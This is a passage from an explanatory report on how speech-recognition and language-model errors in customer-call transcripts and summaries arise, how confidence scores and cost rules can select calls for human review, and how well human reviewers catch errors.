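| Singaporean | 10.9% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 17.4% | 17.3% |

In a 900-word call, Qwen3-ASR would get about 45 words wrong for a General American speaker and about 100 for a Scottish one. The test included only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, so a few unclear voices could shift a figure by a percentage point or two. But all 12 recognisers' error rates were at least 50% higher for the Scottish speakers than for the General American ones, so the gap is unlikely to be specific to one system. 3Play's head of data science said the top recognisers are "very robust" to accents, but that the company hadn't studied this directly.

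An upgrade can also improve transcripts for some customers and worsen them for others. Across all 14 accents, Whisper's average WER fell from 16.0% to 15.0% between large-v2 and large-v3. It fell by almost two-thirds for Indian speakers but rose for South African and Singaporean speakers. An insurer that checked only the average before installing the new version would miss that its South African customers now had worse transcripts.

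People with speech impairments face further problems. Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper invented text more often for people who paused for longer, as people with aphasia often do. In *WhisperD* (2025), Whisper returned nothing for some people with dementia who spoke quietly, and invented text when it couldn't make out their speech. Newer recognisers may do better, but if they don't, an insurer's least reliable records could be those of customers who are especially likely to need its help.

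### How errors reach summaries, scores and records

In another invented call, a customer asks her insurer to drop a late fee and the employee says, "I can't waive that." The speech recogniser transcribes this as "I can waive that." A language model then summarises the call as "Agent agreed to waive the late fee", and the quality-scoring software marks the employee down for waiving the fee without permission. The customer's record now contains a promise that nobody made, and the next employee to open it will probably believe it.

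A better language model can't reliably repair this, because both versions of the sentence make sense. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) gave several language models questions that a recogniser had transcribed from noisy speech. Some models answered much better than others, but transcription errors lowered their accuracy by similar amounts. Models that worked directly from the audio lost less accuracy.

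Transcript errors can also make a summary vague. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries of real phone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, which software had transcribed and translated into English. They checked what share of the most important facts from a correct transcript appeared in each summary. Recognition and translation errors together cut this share nearly in half. Over 90% of the statements in the summaries still seemed to be true, because GPT-4o wrote in more general terms when the text was garbled. A reviewer would find no error to correct in a summary like "The customer discussed her policy", even though it is useless to the next employee.

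The conversations were mostly social and some of the loss came from translation, so summaries of English customer calls should lose less. The 90% figure is also somewhat doubtful, because Sung and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether a conversation supported each statement. When they tested the model on statements that people had labelled as unsupported, it rejected only about 40% of them, although some of those labels were wrong. The model often missed errors about who had done what, which are important in a customer's record.

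Language models can add errors even when the transcript is perfect. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) examined one-sentence claims that a model had written about contact-centre conversations, such as why a customer chose a particular dental plan. Human experts judged 65 of 410 claims (16%) not to be factual. The conversations were synthetic, so speech recognition did not cause these errors. The researchers work for Cresta, which sells software that makes such claims, and they report a very similar share of non-factual claims for its real customers.

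They also left out claims the experts couldn't agree on. One customer said she was "concerned" that her insurance card hadn't arrived, and the experts disagreed about whether she was frustrated. This is a problem for software that scores employees on how customers felt, because even careful people may disagree about the right answer.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) sorts errors in conversation summaries by type. A model may leave out part of the conversation, put events in the wrong order, credit a statement to the wrong speaker, distort someone's view or add outside information.

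Embar and colleagues tested a Cisco system that reduces each customer call to a single reason for calling. On real calls, the reasons written by GPT-3.5 contradicted a human annotator's in 4% to 5% of cases, and those written by Cisco's own smaller model did so in 10% to 14%. Another model judged the contradictions, and it did not count vague reasons as contradictions. These models are old, and newer ones probably do better.

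### Why WER predicts usefulness poorly

Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues at Gallaudet University tested whether WER predicts what viewers think of captions (*How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, 2024). They asked 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to rate the captions on short television clips. Ratings tended to fall as WER rose, but the correlation was only −0.26, so WER accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. A larger study with 71 people compared four accuracy measures with viewers' ratings, and removed the delay between speech and captions in case it had affected the first result. The correlations were again weak.

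Viewers' ratings are an imperfect standard, though. In the first study the clips had no sound, and up to half of the viewers reported errors in captions that professionals had made with about 99% accuracy. Someone who can't hear the speech may also give a good rating to a caption that is fluent but wrong. So the study shows that people care about other things besides accuracy, such as whether they can follow the captions comfortably, but not that WER measures accuracy badly.

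Companies that feed transcripts to software need exact values for details such as phone numbers, email addresses and order codes. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current recognisers on 300 workplace messages that contained such details and were read aloud by people. The recognisers' ranking by WER was only weakly correlated with their ranking by exact values (−0.28). AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest WER, 4.3%, but came twelfth on exact values. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe got the most values right, 91.8%, with a WER of 5.9%.

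Even that recogniser got at least one value wrong in 31% of the recordings, because each recording contained about five values. Many of the errors were in web addresses and computer commands, which customers rarely dictate to an insurer. But the median recogniser also got only 63% of email addresses and 55% of postal addresses right. Accuracy averaged about 94% for numbers, dates and amounts, perhaps because the speakers read clearly from a script.

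WER may also be least informative on the worst calls. *Hallucination Benchmark* (2025) found that WER closely tracked the paper's more detailed measures of invented and distorted content when recognition was good, but much less closely when it was poor. Two poor transcripts with the same WER can therefore differ considerably in how much of their content is invented or distorted.

### Weighting errors by consequence

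Several measures try to count serious errors more heavily. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues tested one that weights errors by how bad caption users rated them in a survey. It hardly differed from plain WER, with a correlation of 0.96. Another measure, ACE, gives an error more weight if the lost word was hard to guess from its context and if the replacement has a very different meaning. This seems sensible for people reading captions but may work badly for policy numbers, since "one" and "five" are similar in meaning but can identify different customers.

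For a company, it makes more sense to weight each error by the chance that it will lead to a wrong action. Wang and colleagues' results can serve as rough weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that recogniser A makes 100 errors in function words and 10 in numbers on a set of calls, while recogniser B makes 40 and 30:

A: 100 × 0.029 + 10 × 0.219 ≈ 5.1 wrong actions

B: 40 × 0.029 + 30 × 0.219 ≈ 7.7 wrong actions

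B makes 70 errors to A's 110 and has a better WER, but it causes about 50% more wrong actions. Wang and colleagues also found that the kind of word that was wrong predicted failures better than whether an important word was wrong.

These weights still count all wrong actions as equally bad. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scores, which count a wrong dose of medicine and a mistyped file path as one error each. An insurer could multiply each expected wrong action by the cost of correcting it, so that a wrong digit in a cancellation counts far more than one in a brochure request.

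## How does a system choose which calls a person checks?

To choose calls for exception review, a company has to estimate how likely each call is to contain a consequential error, and weigh the harm a review would prevent against the cost of the review. Most systems start with confidence scores. These can save a lot of money but miss many errors, so a company also needs rules that send certain calls to a person regardless of their score.

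### Where confidence scores come from

The cheapest score comes from the recogniser itself. At each step, the recogniser gives every piece of text in its vocabulary a number, s, and turns these numbers into probabilities. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, give the standard formula for the confidence of a chosen piece y:

c(y) = exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_v)

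The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a customer says "four seven one nine" on a bad line, and for the third digit the recogniser gives "five" a probability of 0.55 and "one" 0.40. It writes "five" with a confidence score of 0.55. If a word is split into several pieces, the software has to combine their scores, for example by averaging them.

Another method is to run two recognisers and compare their transcripts. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen, 2025) compares transcripts of family life from a small and a large version of Whisper by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. If the transcripts differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the two versions have a lot in common and can make the same mistake.

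A company can also train a separate program to predict errors. Jia and Van hamme's predictor is tiny and uses numbers the recogniser already calculated, such as how the chosen word ranked against the alternatives. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) instead retrained Whisper to score each word of a finished transcript using the recording. Their smallest version matched a strong conventional predictor on familiar data and beat it on eight unfamiliar datasets. Training a predictor requires recordings with correct transcripts, which a company can collect during full review.

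Finally, a language model can act as a judge by reading the transcript and estimating whether it is right. It may flag "please cancel my polish" as nonsense, but from the text alone it can't detect that policy 4759 should be 4719.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the words with a score of 0.9, about 90% should be correct. To test this, researchers group words by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its words that are correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of words in each group, is the expected calibration error. Jia and Van hamme measured it for a recogniser's own probabilities and for their predictor:

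| Recordings | Gap for the recogniser's own probabilities (points) | Gap for the separate predictor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Dinner-party conversation | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Volunteers' recordings, with a predictor trained on audiobooks | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| Volunteers' recordings, with a predictor trained on similar recordings | 23.8 | 2.3 |

Recognisers' confidence scores are usually too high, and the excess was much larger on conversation than on audiobooks. The predictor corrected most of the excess on the volunteers' recordings, but only after Jia and Van hamme trained it on similar recordings. An insurer should therefore calibrate scores on its own calls rather than rely on a vendor's calibration.

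A score can rank words well without being well calibrated. On the audiobooks, the recogniser's own probabilities were less well calibrated than the predictor's but slightly better at ranking. A randomly chosen correct word scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time with the recogniser's probabilities, compared with 90% with the predictor's. A company that reviews its lowest-scored calls needs good ranking, but if it wants to compare the chance of an error with the cost of a review, it needs calibrated probabilities. It can get these from an uncalibrated score by having people check some calls in each score range and counting the errors.

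### From word scores to a call score

The simplest call score is the average of all the word scores, but this hides isolated errors. *AI Knowledge Assist* (Laskar, Bouvier Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 855 words per call in a month of transcripts from 20 companies. In a call of that length, if 854 words score 0.98 and one digit of a policy number scores 0.30, the average falls by less than 0.001.

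Average confidence scores are better at finding calls that are transcribed badly throughout. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. For every recogniser, transcripts with lower average scores tended to have higher word error rates, with correlations from −0.42 for AssemblyAI to −0.88 for IBM.

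The lowest word score in the call is more sensitive to isolated errors than the average. *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures* (2024) tested both the sentence average and the lowest word score for deciding which transcripts a language model should correct. The best cutoffs were 0.95 for the average and 0.7 for the lowest word. The lowest word score may work for a sentence, but almost any 855-word call will contain a low-scoring word, such as a mumbled "um", so this rule would send nearly every call to a person.

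Multiplying the word scores gives the chance that every word is right, if the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent. That is too strict a test for a whole call. A call with 855 words, each scored 0.99, gets about 0.0002, although most of the expected eight or nine errors would probably be harmless.

It makes more sense to multiply only the scores of words that the company will act on. If each digit of a four-digit policy number scores 0.99, the chance that the number is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If one of those digits scores 0.55 instead, the chance rises to 47%. A company can also train a predictor on calls that people have checked. The predictor estimates the chance of a consequential error directly from these field scores, the average score and the amount of silence.

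Word scores also miss many errors. Kuhn and colleagues chose the best cutoff for each transcript after seeing the correct answers, an advantage a company wouldn't have in practice. Even so, the cutoffs missed 36% to 64% of the wrong words they were meant to flag, depending on the recogniser, and about half of the words they did flag were correct. The best cutoff averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so an insurer that changes vendors has to set a new one.

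These figures also leave out 7,489 words that the recognisers dropped, because a missing word has no score. If the recogniser drops the "not" from "do not cancel my policy", every remaining word can still have a high score.

### Why invented sentences can score highly

After Whisper has written "thank you for", the word "watching" is likely even if the line is silent, so most of an invented sentence can score highly. Frieske and Shi (2024) point out in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* that invented text resembles sentences the recogniser would be likely to produce anyway. A sentence can therefore score highly just because it is ordinary. Scores should work better for policy numbers, because unclear audio spreads the probability over several digits.

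*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of detecting invented text in Whisper's transcripts of company earnings calls. Human annotators had found invented text in 24% of 3,611 transcripts, far more often than Zolkepli's automatic search of similar recordings suggested. The rate was higher partly because the annotators also counted single inserted words, such as "was".

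Whisper calculates three warning signs as it transcribes: the average probability of its words, how repetitive the text is and the chance that nobody is speaking. A detector that used these signs to find invented text got an F1 score of 24%, lower than flagging every transcript would have scored. F1 combines the share of inventions that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A language model that read the transcripts without the correct text to compare them with got 33%, about the same as flagging everything.

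A detector that used the numbers inside Whisper's decoder did much better. It found 63% of the transcripts with invented text, and 68% of its alarms were correct. But building this kind of detector requires access to the recogniser's internals, so it may not be possible with a vendor's online service.

### When is a review worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a call contains a consequential error, c the catch rate, L the cost of an uncaught error and R the cost of a review. If nobody reviews the call, the expected cost is p × L. A review costs R, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so the expected cost is R + p × (1 − c) × L. Reviewing is cheaper when:

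p × L > R + p × (1 − c) × L

Subtracting p × (1 − c) × L from both sides gives the rule:

p × c × L > R

The left side is the harm a review is expected to prevent. The company should review any call where p is above R / (c × L).

The rule is a version of the "reject option", which C. K. Chow developed in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. It lets a machine leave a character unclassified, at a fixed cost. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses how errors fall as the machine rejects more characters. If a correct answer costs nothing, the machine should reject a character whenever the chance of misclassifying it exceeds the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. With perfect reviewers, c is 1 and the two rules are the same.

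A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 calls a day, and 400 of the transcripts contain a consequential error. A review costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $50. If reviewers catch every error, a call is worth reviewing when its transcript has more than a 4% chance of a consequential error ($2 / $50). This threshold would be higher if reviewers missed some errors.

The average chance of an error is also 4%, so reviewing every call is no better for the insurer than reviewing none. Now suppose the insurer has a confidence score for each call, and the 2,000 lowest-scored calls contain 280 of the 400 errors.

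| Calls reviewed | Cost of reviews | Uncaught errors | Cost of errors | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | 0 | $0 | $20,000 |
| None | $0 | 400 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2,000 at random | $4,000 | 320 | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| The 2,000 lowest-scored | $4,000 | 120 | $6,000 | $10,000 |

Reviewing the 2,000 lowest-scored calls halves the cost and leaves 120 errors among the 8,000 unchecked calls, a rate of 1.5%. The whole saving comes from the score, since reviewing 2,000 random calls saves nothing. Only 14% of the selected calls contain an error, but each review costs $2 and prevents an average of $7 in losses.

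The insurer's numbers are invented, but they aren't wildly optimistic. Its score flags 70% of the calls with an error and 18% of those without. In a pilot for *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), a cutoff of 0.93 on Google's scores flagged 85% of the utterances with an error and 25% of those without. The comparison is imperfect because an utterance is much shorter than a call, and because the researchers picked the cutoff on the same 480 utterances they used to measure it.

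The insurer may also benefit from reviewing more than 2,000 calls. Whether another review is worthwhile depends on the chance of an error in the next call it would review, not the average among all unchecked calls. If the next 500 calls contained 30 errors, or 6%, reviewing them would cost $1,000 and save $1,500.

The costs also vary from call to call. If an error costs $500 in a cancellation and $5 in a brochure request, the thresholds are 0.4% and 40%, so the insurer should rank calls by p × L instead of by p alone. It could also lower R by sending the reviewer only a short clip of the policy number. If checking the clip costs 20 cents, the threshold for an ordinary $50 error falls to 0.4%.

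### The curve of error against automation

A company can see its options by plotting the error rate among unchecked calls against the share of calls it leaves unchecked. The insurer's error rate is 1.5% when 80% of calls go unchecked and 4% when all of them do. With a useless score, the curve would be flat at 4%, because any group of unchecked calls would contain errors at the same rate. A good score keeps the curve low until most calls go unchecked.

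Kocharov and colleagues measured a curve like this for speech. They combined the disagreement between their two versions of Whisper, confidence scores and other features into one score, and accepted transcripts that scored above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Speech accepted | Average WER of accepted speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 9% |
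| 0.9 | 8% | 6% |

The recordings came from microphones that young children wore at home, so they were much harder to transcribe than most phone calls. The transcripts were unusable as a whole, but selection picked out about a third of the speech that was transcribed fairly well. Even the strictest cutoff left a WER of 6%, and it rejected over 90% of the speech. A company that promises its customers a very low error rate may find that no cutoff achieves it.

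The best place to stop on the curve depends on the costs of reviews and errors, which the curve doesn't show. For the insurer, it is the point where reviewing one more call would prevent 0.04 errors. At $50 per error, that saves $2, the same as the cost of the review.

### Experiments with human transcribers

The clearest experiment on sending low-scored speech to people had university lecturers in Valencia correct automatic transcripts of their own videos. In *Efficiency and usability study of innovative computer-aided transcription strategies* (Valor Miró, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues, 2015), lecturers who checked only the lowest-scored words, typically 10% to 20% of the total, took 2.2 minutes per minute of video. Those who checked everything took 5.2 minutes.

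The quicker method left a WER of 8%, because the scores had identified only about half of the errors. The lecturers also removed only slightly more errors per minute of work, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. So most of the time saved came from checking less. This can still be worthwhile if the remaining errors do little harm, but 11 of the 23 lecturers went back to checking everything because they wanted perfect transcripts.

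The recogniser was much worse than current ones, but Kuhn and colleagues also got a disappointing result with Whisper in 2025. They asked 36 people to correct its transcripts while the audio played, and underlining the words with low scores didn't help them remove more errors.

Selection works better if it also accounts for correction time. *Transcribing Against Time* (2017) describes earlier work by Sperber and colleagues, who chose segments by combining confidence scores with a model of the transcriber's time. This took 25% less time than using confidence scores alone. One long segment can be quicker to correct than several isolated words, since the transcriber doesn't have to work out the context each time.

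### Decision models in call centres

Companies can sort calls by topic or outcome with a decision model, a new kind of AI that picks an answer from a list and gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (November 2026), Laskar, Fu and TN compared nine decision models with 13 language models on data from Dialpad, the business-phone company they work for.

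Six of the tasks were classification tasks, including assigning one of 30 outcome labels to each of 524 calls and answering 2,938 yes-or-no questions about whether employees had followed procedures. A language model, Qwen-3.8-27B, had the highest average accuracy, 78.6%, and the best decision model, Gemini-Decision-1, got 76.2%. JEV, from the company TypeSafe AI, got 75.5% and was the cheapest at about 9 cents per 1,000 requests, so cost is no obstacle to running a decision model on every call.

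The probabilities were useful for routing. JEV identified customers' intents correctly 78.7% of the time overall, but 97.1% of the time when its probability was at least 0.9. With the same cutoff, three decision models answered the yes-or-no questions about procedures and service quality correctly 91% to 96% of the time. Their error rate of 4% to 9% is at or above the insurer's threshold, so if those errors cost $50 each, a person should check even the high-scoring answers as a group.

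The share of answers above the cutoff also varied a lot. For call outcomes, four of the five best decision models gave their answers a probability of at least 0.9 on only 14% to 28% of calls. The fifth did so on 44%, but was right on only 75% of those calls.

The models' most serious weakness was failing to recognise requests that fitted none of the options. Eight of the nine decision models recognised only 6% to 27% of these, while Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 87%. JEV made 14 errors on intents with a probability of at least 0.9, and in 12 of them it gave an intent to a request that had none. An unusual call can therefore get a high score and skip review, although it may be the kind that most needs a person to check it.

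Laskar and colleagues used stored labels whose origin they couldn't document, and the customer requests in the intent task were synthetic. They recommend human review before any consequential use. Their scores also can't replace a recogniser's confidence score, because a decision model can correctly identify that a customer wants to cancel and still pass on the wrong policy number.

### Automated judges

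Companies also use AI to check the output of other AI, such as call summaries. Laskar and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely each model's verdicts agreed with those of two stronger models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best language model scored 0.60 and the best decision model 0.52. No people judged the outputs, so these scores don't measure whether the verdicts were right.

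Some judges were also sensitive to irrelevant details. When Laskar and colleagues showed the best decision model two responses and then swapped them, it chose whichever came first in 46% of pairs. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this problem. A high probability was also only a weak sign that a preference was correct.

A cheap judge can still reduce costs if it passes difficult cases to a better one. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted JEV's verdict when its probability was high and otherwise sent the pair of responses to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, this method sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On two harder sets, it sent 74% and cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone. *Selective Invocation for Multilingual ASR* (2025) similarly sends difficult audio to a stronger speech recogniser. An insurer could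 add a step like this before human review, so that people check only the calls that better software can't settle.

AI judges need a source to check the output against. Li and colleagues asked JEV and two GPT models whether AI-written answers contained invented content, without giving them any source. The judges agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, but their average confidence was 91% to 96%. A judge that reads a transcript without the recording similarly has no source to check it against.

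Li and colleagues also show how to set a cutoff with little data. With about 100 labelled examples, choosing the cutoff that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Choosing it using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy cut the risk to about 5%.

### Rules that ignore the score

Some calls should go to a person however high they score. For the insurer, these could include:

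- complaints, because the company may later rely on its record of what the customer said
- cancellations, because a mistake can leave someone uninsured
- calls from vulnerable customers, such as people who are seriously ill or recently bereaved, who may find it harder to notice or correct a mistake
- payments above a fixed amount, because L grows with the sum.

The cost rule supports most of these choices. If an error could send $10,000 to the wrong account, a 0.1% chance of that error means an expected loss of $10, which is more than the $2 cost of a review. Few companies can reliably estimate a chance that small, so a fixed limit is safer than trusting the score.

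Other rules can target known weaknesses of the recogniser. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of spam calls, excluded recordings with less than 25% speech from its analysis because Whisper tends to invent text on them. The most common word in their transcripts was "thank", followed by "beep". An insurer could send calls with this little speech to a person instead of discarding them.

A rule that uses the transcript to select calls can miss a call if the transcript is wrong. If the recogniser drops the word "complaint", a search for that word won't find the call. Where possible, the insurer should base its rules on other information, such as a note of vulnerability in the customer's record or the size of a payment in its accounts.

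The insurer can calculate what these rules cost. Suppose they add 600 calls a day that the score would have left unchecked, and 1.5% of those calls contain an error. The extra reviews cost $1,200 and catch nine errors, so they save money only if those errors would have cost more than about $133 each. That seems likely for a policy cancelled by mistake, but not for a complaint filed under the wrong heading.

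## How many of the machine's errors do reviewers catch?

People who correct machine transcripts remove between about a third and more than 90% of the errors. In the studies below, professional transcriptionists editing medical notes did best and amateurs correcting live captions did worst. A company therefore has to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch, and the result can change which calls are worth reviewing.

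### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, even when other information contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. A person can follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer approves the cancellation of policy 4759 because the form has that number by mistake. A person can also miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a complaint missing from the call summary.

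The review also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

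Rating a mammogram takes judgement, so a radiologist who disagrees with the software can reasonably wonder whether she is wrong. But a reviewer who doubts a policy number in a transcript can usually check it by playing the recording.

Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others, all of which gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Many participants in the other nine were online workers who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. So an insurance employee may check more carefully than these experiments suggest, at least at the start of her shift.

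### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people looked for targets in images, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. People found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, they looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that there was nothing to find. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they had become less willing to say that a target was there, not simply worse at the task.

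The invented insurer's error rate is close to the lower figure. If 4% of transcripts contain a consequential error, a reviewer who checks every call will see 24 good transcripts for each bad one. Among the 2,000 calls with the lowest confidence scores, one in seven (14%) contains an error. Selecting low-confidence calls for review may therefore raise the catch rate as well as save money, though these experiments did not test people reading transcripts.

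### Checking AI suggestions against a source

The largest recent experiment on checking AI suggestions used tables instead of speech. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly found in it, and the worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

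Workers caught 82% of simple errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding a reporting rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. An insurer could see a similar pattern, where reviewers fix misspelt names but approve a summary that confuses cancelling a policy with not renewing it.

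These catch rates may be higher than a call centre would get. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so the workers had plenty of errors to keep them alert. They also had the source in front of them, unlike a reviewer who sees only a transcript.

The experiment also required half of the workers to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this group marked fewer figures as wrong. The effect was small, but it is a good reason to make correcting a transcript nearly as quick as approving it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Workers who liked AI more missed more errors, and their attitude to AI predicted their accuracy better than age or sex did.

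### Correcting machine transcripts

Some of the most detailed evidence on transcripts comes from hospitals. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues followed 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist edited the draft, and the doctor then checked and signed it. The researchers counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's care, including indirectly through billing or a lawsuit.

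| Version of the notes | All errors | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 8,161 | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced errors by 94%, and clinically significant ones by 91%. The doctors then removed 29% of the remaining errors, including about half of the clinically significant ones. The doctors' task was harder because the transcriptionists had already fixed most of the obvious mistakes. The doctors also typically signed a note about a day after it came back to them, when they may have forgotten exactly what they had said.

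Every reviewer missed an error in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor dictated a dose every four hours "PRN", which means "as needed". The recogniser dropped "PRN", so the instruction in the signed note was to take the drug every four hours. The sentence still makes sense without "PRN", so nothing in it would prompt a reader to check. Missing words made up 35% of the errors in the drafts and 41% in the signed notes, which suggests that people overlook them somewhat more often than other errors.

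The true number of errors is probably higher than the table shows. When two annotators searched a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. If people whose only task is to find errors miss that many, an insurer has reason to doubt any reviewer who seems to catch everything.

People correct far fewer errors when they can't stop the recording. In Kuhn and colleagues' test of underlined words, participants couldn't replay the audio and reduced a WER of around 6% by only about half.

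The same team also studied live captions in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025). Sixty people, mostly computer science students, worked in groups of three. Each group corrected the captions of a ten-minute German science video as it played. The groups divided the work in four ways. In some, all three edited freely, while in others they took turns or heard the audio with a delay of up to 20 seconds.

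The groups cut the WER from 9.3% to an average of 6.2%, removing a third of the errors. The best group reached 5.2% and the worst 7.4%. How they divided the work made no significant difference. The improvement was still useful. In a separate test, 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people found captions with a WER of 2% to 5% significantly easier to understand than those with 10% to 15%.

Correcting live captions also took up most of the editors' attention. They answered fewer questions about the video than people who had only watched it (4.0 on average against 5.5), and 33 of the 60 said they couldn't follow the content at all. An insurer therefore shouldn't expect an employee to listen properly to a customer while correcting the transcript of the call.

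There is little comparable evidence on summaries. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that reviewers often prefer AI-written notes and rate them well for organisation and thoroughness, although the notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment. A reviewer's opinion of a summary is therefore a poor substitute for checking the summary against the call.

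### When typing afresh is quicker

Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of automatic speech recognition quality on human transcription latency*, gave online workers machine drafts of varying accuracy and found that starting from a draft was slower than typing from scratch unless the draft's WER was below about 30%. Typing from scratch can take more than five times the length of the recording, so a draft has to be very poor to be slower. The researchers also warn that transcribers may not realise when they should give up on a draft.

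*Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (2016) reports a similar pattern for accuracy. Editing the draft gave about the same quality on average as retyping it, but retyping was better for segments with many errors.

English recognisers now usually have average error rates well below 30% on customer calls, but they transcribe some recordings very badly. The recognisers tested on Gulf Arabic calls had error rates above 30%. A company can use a call's average confidence score to find the worst drafts and hide them from the reviewer, who then types the few details that matter.

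*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (Patient Care Online, 2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The AI-written replies often missed the clinical context, and in some cases they could add editing work. The same could happen with call summaries, so a company should time its employees with and without AI drafts.

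### The insurer with imperfect reviewers

The invented insurer's figures looked good partly because its reviewers caught every error. Suppose instead that they catch 70% of errors, and that a review still costs $2 and an uncaught error $50.

| Calls reviewed | Cost of reviews | Errors caught | Uncaught errors | Cost of errors | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | 280 | 120 | $6,000 | $26,000 |
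| None | $0 | 0 | 400 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The 2,000 lowest-scored | $4,000 | 196 | 204 | $10,200 | $14,200 |

Reviewing every call now costs $6,000 a day more than reviewing none. Reviewing the 2,000 selected calls is still the cheapest of the three options, but it costs $4,200 more than it did with perfect reviewers. The cost rule's threshold for reviewing a call rises from a 4% chance of an error to 5.7% ($2 / (0.7 × $50)). The next 500 calls, of which 6% contain an error, were clearly worth reviewing before, but reviewing them would now cost $1,000 and save $1,050.

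A lower catch rate is therefore a reason to review fewer calls, although a manager who has just learned that errors are getting through may want people to check more. Another option is to improve the reviews, which would be worthwhile if it didn't cost too much.

The table also assumes that reviewers never add errors to a correct transcript. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him", which is harmless, but some false corrections matter. In the greenhouse gas experiment, one correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the reporting rules, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

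If the insurer's reviewers introduced a consequential error into 1% of the correct transcripts they checked, full review would add 96 errors a day and cost $30,800 in total. Reviewing only the selected calls would add about 17 errors a day, because reviewers would check fewer correct transcripts, and would cost about $15,060 in total.

### Controls and the evidence for them

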